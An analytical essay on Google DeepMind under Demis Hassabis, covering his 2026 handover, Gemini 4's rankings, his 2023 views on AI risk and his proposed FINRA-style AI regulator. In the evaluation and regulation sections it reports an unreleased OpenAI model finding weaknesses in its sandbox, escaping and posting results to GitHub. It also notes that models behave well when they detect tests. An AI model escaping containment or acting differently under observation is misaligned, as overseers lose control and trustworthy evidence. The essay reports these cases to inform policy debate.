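Some staff also objected to Google's work with the Pentagon. In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, resigned over the deal, and a group of the lab's London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks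 through Britain's conciliation service.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, said on the August podcast that researchers from several companies were flocking to Anthropic because many of them cared about more than money. Nolan found that many Google employees had barely noticed the Pentagon deal, so money and the wish to be winning probably explain more of the departures, though Field may be right about some researchers. Still, Hassabis considered only what a lab gains from its customers, and the lab lost at least one safety researcher over the Pentagon deal.

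### Hassabis hands over the lab

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis gave their reasons for the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that it would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture" and for Isomorphic Labs.

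Semafor's reporting supports part of this. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Albergotti also put Google's models about six months behind the leaders on coding.

Engineers told Fortune's Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and one said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google denied that power was shifting and said Hassabis was often in the London office.

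These accounts are mostly compatible, since Hassabis could have tired of the job while Google became dissatisfied with the results. In 2023 he told Patel that he was "very excited about this new role and actually doing more products". Three years later he gave up the product work but kept the science. Google still didn't separate research from products. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the Gemini models, the lab's frontier research and the Gemini app, so Pichai apparently still believed in the feedback loop.

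Patel was more doubtful on The Verge's podcast that month. He said that the money in AI came from writing software and automating business processes, while Hassabis wanted to pursue AGI, protein folding and world models, which are systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Patel thought the commercial work and Hassabis's goals were "getting ever farther apart". Field agreed that companies wanted products immediately and that they begrudged the long-term research that sometimes leads to them.

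Patel was right about Hassabis's interests, but AGI may be more closely tied to product work than protein folding is. If coding agents speed up AI research, the most profitable product is also a route to AGI, as many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. If Hassabis is right that text and code alone won't get there, a lab guided by profit will miss something essential. His position deserves to be taken seriously, but it is hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2023 that the product roadmap and the research roadmap were "very complementary".

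### The recovery that had almost no chance

Kan and colleagues drew the harshest conclusion from the handover, writing two days later that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They blamed a slow, timid and bureaucratic culture and the decision to sell so many chips to competitors. They put the odds that new leaders could successfully start afresh at "basically zero". Patel and Field both thought this went too far.

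They were proved right in less than twelve weeks. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in the world overall and second as a coding agent, although Google had released it only to selected users. FutureSearch had also been too pessimistic. In August it expected Gemini 4 to become generally available in June 2027, but Google shipped it on 13 October 2026.

Carbon soon lost its lead, and by 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model third. As a coding agent, Neon roughly matched Anthropic's best models at about half the cost per task, though Google's lab had neglected coding a year earlier.

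The new management can't take most of the credit, because Google was already training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped aside. Under him, the lab had neglected coding but had also started the models that made up for it. Kan and colleagues may yet be right that selling chips to rivals will hurt Google in the long term, but a forecast of zero ruled out even one successful autumn. Google led for less than three weeks and then fell to third place, which is much closer to Field's prediction on the podcast that it could reach the top again but would mostly be catching up.

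## The risks Hassabis named and the rules he wanted

Just after Hassabis called himself incredibly competitive, Patel turned to the dangers of AI, which took up much of the last part of the interview. They discussed very different kinds of harm, and Hassabis thought some were much closer than others.

| Risk | How near Hassabis thought it was in July 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Unlikely, and not a matter of the next few years |
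| Misuse by criminals or hostile states | "Quite theoretical" so far, but important from then on |
| Unexpected behaviour from combinations of AI systems | No date, but worth studying in advance |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Already here, with a "very, very pressing need" for a remedy |
| Low-paid work labelling data | Already here, and possibly temporary |

The table omits job losses because Hassabis hardly discussed them. In his introduction, Patel wondered whether talk of extinction distracted from problems like AI replacing creative workers. Hollywood's writers were on strike at the time, partly over AI. Patel later asked whether it was right to pay people to teach a computer that might then displace other people. Hassabis replied that this work made AI safer and more useful, which may be true but doesn't help the people who lose their jobs.

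### Why he signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hassabis signed it, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He gave Patel roughly this argument:

- Systems close to AGI might be able to cause a catastrophe on that scale, though he thought it unlikely and didn't know when it could happen.
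- Neither the AI of 2023 nor that of the next few years would pose this danger.
- Preparing for it means years of research and of talks with governments, academics and civil society, while the technology keeps accelerating.
- The work should therefore start at once, because nobody wants to begin it "on the eve" of the danger.

The argument works even if extinction is very unlikely, since nobody could undo it. It is weaker on timing. Hassabis allowed "the next five, 10, whatever it is, years" for preparation, but he also thought something like AGI might arrive within ten. Counting from July 2023, five years would end in July 2028, about three months before the start of the period in which he now expects AGI, and ten years would end in 2033, almost four years after that period closes. Each time he brings his forecast forward, his reasoning requires faster preparation. But according to The Stanford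 Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), in May 2026 he was still calling for more international coordination on regulation "within the next five to 10 years".

### "Bold and responsible"

Patel saw a contradiction in signing the statement while racing to win. He said AI companies seemed to be asking for regulation because otherwise "raw capitalism will drive us off the cliff". Hassabis agreed that there was a tension and called it a creative one. He said Google wanted to be "bold and responsible", which meant pursuing AI's benefits for medicine, science and the climate while trying to foresee the problems that success would bring. He thought people had failed to foresee such problems with social media.

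AlphaFold shows what he meant. Before releasing its protein structures, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts, including specialists in bioethics and biosecurity, and made small changes to what it released. The experts overwhelmingly thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks, so DeepMind gave up very little by being responsible. Patel was asking about cases where Google would lose customers by being cautious. In those cases, a company needs to decide in advance which test results would stop a launch and who could enforce that decision if colleagues wanted to go ahead. Hassabis mentioned neither, so "bold and responsible" names the tension without explaining how Google would resolve it.

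He had a better answer by 2026. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, he said the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs can each release a model now or spend three more months making it safer. Each would prefer both waiting to both rushing. But a lab that rushes can win customers if its rival waits, and avoids losing them if its rival rushes too, so both rush.

If that is right, a lab chief can compete hard and still sincerely ask for regulation, because a rule that binds every lab would give them all an outcome they prefer. This is a reply to the suggestion of hypocrisy, but accepting it also means conceding Patel's main point, since one company's promise to be responsible will be hard to keep when its competitors make no such promise.

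Hassabis told the Stanford audience that if he had a magic wand, AGI would have been built in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but researchers could have used specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases in the meantime. He said the success of chatbots changed that by making the technology so commercially important.

### Evaluations and human raters

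His main remedy in 2023 was better evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. If a system passed, people would know it was safe and reliable "in these particular ways". Researchers had suggested plenty of tests, but he considered them "theoretical and philosophical" and not yet practical. One obstacle was that nobody had rigorously defined the properties to test for, even in the human brain.

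He said this partly in answer to a question about labour. The Verge had just published an investigation with *New York Magazine* into the people who label training data, many of them low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and India. Patel asked whether AI would always need them. Hassabis said that his lab was careful to pay living wages, and that using human raters, who label data or judge a model's answers, was the best way to test safety at the time. Labs needed so many raters because good independent tests didn't exist. Such tests would let a lab measure many properties directly, with fewer people reading answers.

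He also thought that models could do much of the routine rating themselves, and people could check the results at the end. AlphaZero had improved similarly, by playing against itself, and DeepMind then tested it against an outside opponent. Anthropic had published a similar method for chatbots in December 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

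The rules of chess settle who won, but conversation has no equivalent, so two language models can share a blind spot and both approve the same bad answer. A human check at the end will catch this if it happens often. But if one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and people check 1,000 answers, they have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a dangerous one. Hassabis's scheme is fine for the "bread and butter rating" he had in mind, but much weaker at catching rare, dangerous answers.

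Testing is still immature. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Once models reach the top score on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. Recent models also often pick up signs that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

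Patel also worried that AI systems connected to each other may do things nobody predicted, and he said there was no rigorous way to test for that. Hassabis agreed ("Right, exactly") and wanted researchers to study the problem ahead of time. He then described the danger mainly as "bad actors" exploiting the new behaviour, though connected systems can also go wrong without bad actors.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. An unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a website for sharing code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, used them to get out, and posted the results on GitHub. Nobody had asked it to do anything malicious.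 OpenAI concluded that developers have to monitor an agent's whole task, because steps that each look harmless can be harmful together.

### Marking what AI has made

Patel also asked about model collapse, the worry that language models will get worse as they train on text that other language models wrote. If chatbots fill the web with false statements, a model that checks those statements online will find them confirmed. Hassabis proposed watermarking, which hides a signal in a picture, recording or perhaps a text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. He wanted to build the watermark into the model that generates the content and make it hard or impossible to remove. Watermarking would also help against deepfakes, and he thought a solution was "on the horizon".

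Google DeepMind released a watermarking tool, SynthID, seven weeks after the interview. It first marked only images. Google later extended it to audio, video and text, and made the text version free for other developers. For text, the software uses a secret key to bias the model's choice among likely next words. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can measure whether the words fit the key's pattern more often than they would by chance.

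Hassabis delivered on the proposal quickly, but the watermark can still be removed. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the signal in text, and a short factual answer offers few word choices in which to embed it. Someone running an open model can leave the watermark out, so content without one may still be AI-generated. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis listed watermarking AI-generated images among the best practices that a regulator's tests could check, but he didn't mention watermarking text.

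### The rogue state and the MacBook

Patel then raised two cases that rules on big companies wouldn't cover. In the first, the United States, the European Union and China agree on a framework, but North Korea or Iran ignores it and becomes a centre for dangerous research. Hassabis accepted that this could happen. He said he had been urging governments, mostly the British and American ones, to make any safeguards international, though he didn't know how likely that was. But Patel's example already assumed a broad agreement, and Hassabis didn't suggest what to do about a country that ignores it.

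The second case was an individual running an open model on a MacBook. A government can hold Google responsible for what runs in its data centres, but Patel asked whether it would also have to limit what laptops and Intel's chips can do. Hassabis said he worried about this. Open release speeds up science and gives access to many developers, but also to malicious people. He thought open release was acceptable for now because the systems were "not that sophisticated". He told Patel "I don't have any answers for you" about what governments should do later, and called it a question for the whole of society.

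That is fair, since the head of an AI lab shouldn't decide what people may do with their own computers. But whether a restriction could work is partly a technical question, and he was well placed to answer it. An open model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. After that, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards, so any effective control has to come mostly before release.

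In February 2025, Hassabis was still asking how to stop bad actors "repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he cited the spread of open models while explaining Google's changed approach to military work. Once a model is open, he said, "the whole world can use it for anything".

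In July 2026, Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that within 18 months open models could have the dangerous hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, along with far graver biological and nuclear capabilities. He stressed that the big labs' own future models would be dangerous too. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that he told a summit in Dublin in October that AI systems weren't yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two.

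### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. It would create an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers with the industry's money, under the supervision of a government agency. As Hassabis described it, the process would go like this:

1. The body sets benchmarks and keeps updating them. Any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed.
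2. Labs voluntarily share such models with the body for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
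5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

Tests were Hassabis's main remedy in 2023 as well. By 2026 he wanted an institution to run them. Open models would also need approval before release in America, which partly answered the MacBook question. He had hoped for international rules in 2023, but now he wanted the United States to set standards first and other countries to build on them.

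Events in Washington had helped persuade him. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis told Axios this was "a bit of a wake-up call" and said he wanted the new body running before the end of the year. Thomas had also proposed such a body in April, and Google had published its own version in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

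Rivals Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. Critics had several objections, the first of which was about funding. Kahn notes that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent, which would help, but FINRA's board also has an independent majority.

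Others feared that the rules would protect the big companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups don't. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* counters that the plan avoids this by exempting models below the frontier. The exemption protects most small firms, but not a start-up about to catch up with Google. It also doesn't address the opposite danger, that a regulator will be too lenient with the companies that fund it.

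The exemption could also weaken the plan if the benchmarks for a frontier model rise as the best models improve. A model that needed testing one year might then be exempt the next, although it would be just as dangerous. An open model that trails the leaders and runs on a laptop could easily become exempt this way.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis said the tests must prove effective before they become mandatory, but he gave no deadline and didn't say who would decide whether they had. The science of testing is so unsettled that a lab could argue for years that the tests were still unproven.

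The review also happens too late for some of the risks he cares about most. OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox during internal testing, before any release, and a lab could use a self-improving system for months without selling it. Nguyen and colleagues would give the evaluators access to models that labs use only internally, and Thomas would make those models pass safety tests as well. Covering internal models would probably do more to address the danger behind the extinction statement than any other change critics suggested.

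Patel's rogue state is still a problem because the plan relies mainly on access to American customers, which matters to a foreign company but not to an army building a model for itself. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubts that China would heed an American body at all, and notes that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. The man with the MacBook could probably still run his model. Thomas expects regulation to work much better on businesses than on individuals, because a determined person can get round any block.

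### Slowing down

In July 2023 Hassabis said nothing to Patel about slowing AI down, and he hoped his merged lab would make breakthroughs faster. By 2026 a slowdown was part of his plan. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Google still kept releasing new models that autumn. Hassabis no longer ran the lab by then, and by his own account of the prisoner's dilemma, no company will stop alone. Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety.

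In October Hassabis sounded more wary of legislation. 澎湃新闻 reports that he said laws written in a hurry, before people understand the technology well enough, will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. He had made a similar point at Stanford, saying that a rule based on the AI of two years earlier would already be long out of date. These views fit his July plan, which leaves the details to a body that can revise its tests every few months. But making the tests mandatory would require a law, and Thomas thinks a fully effective regulator would too. If AGI is two to three years away, waiting until people understand the technology would also mean preparing just before the danger arrives, which Hassabis had warned Patel against.

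Hassabis has kept asking for international cooperation. On 1 December, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), he publicly supported a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in favour of human oversight and safety standards that keep up with the technology. The American and Chinese governments had taken a small step in that direction in November, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. North Korea and Iran, the countries in Patel's example, did not take part in those talks. Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of that agreement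 in the written statements released after the talks.
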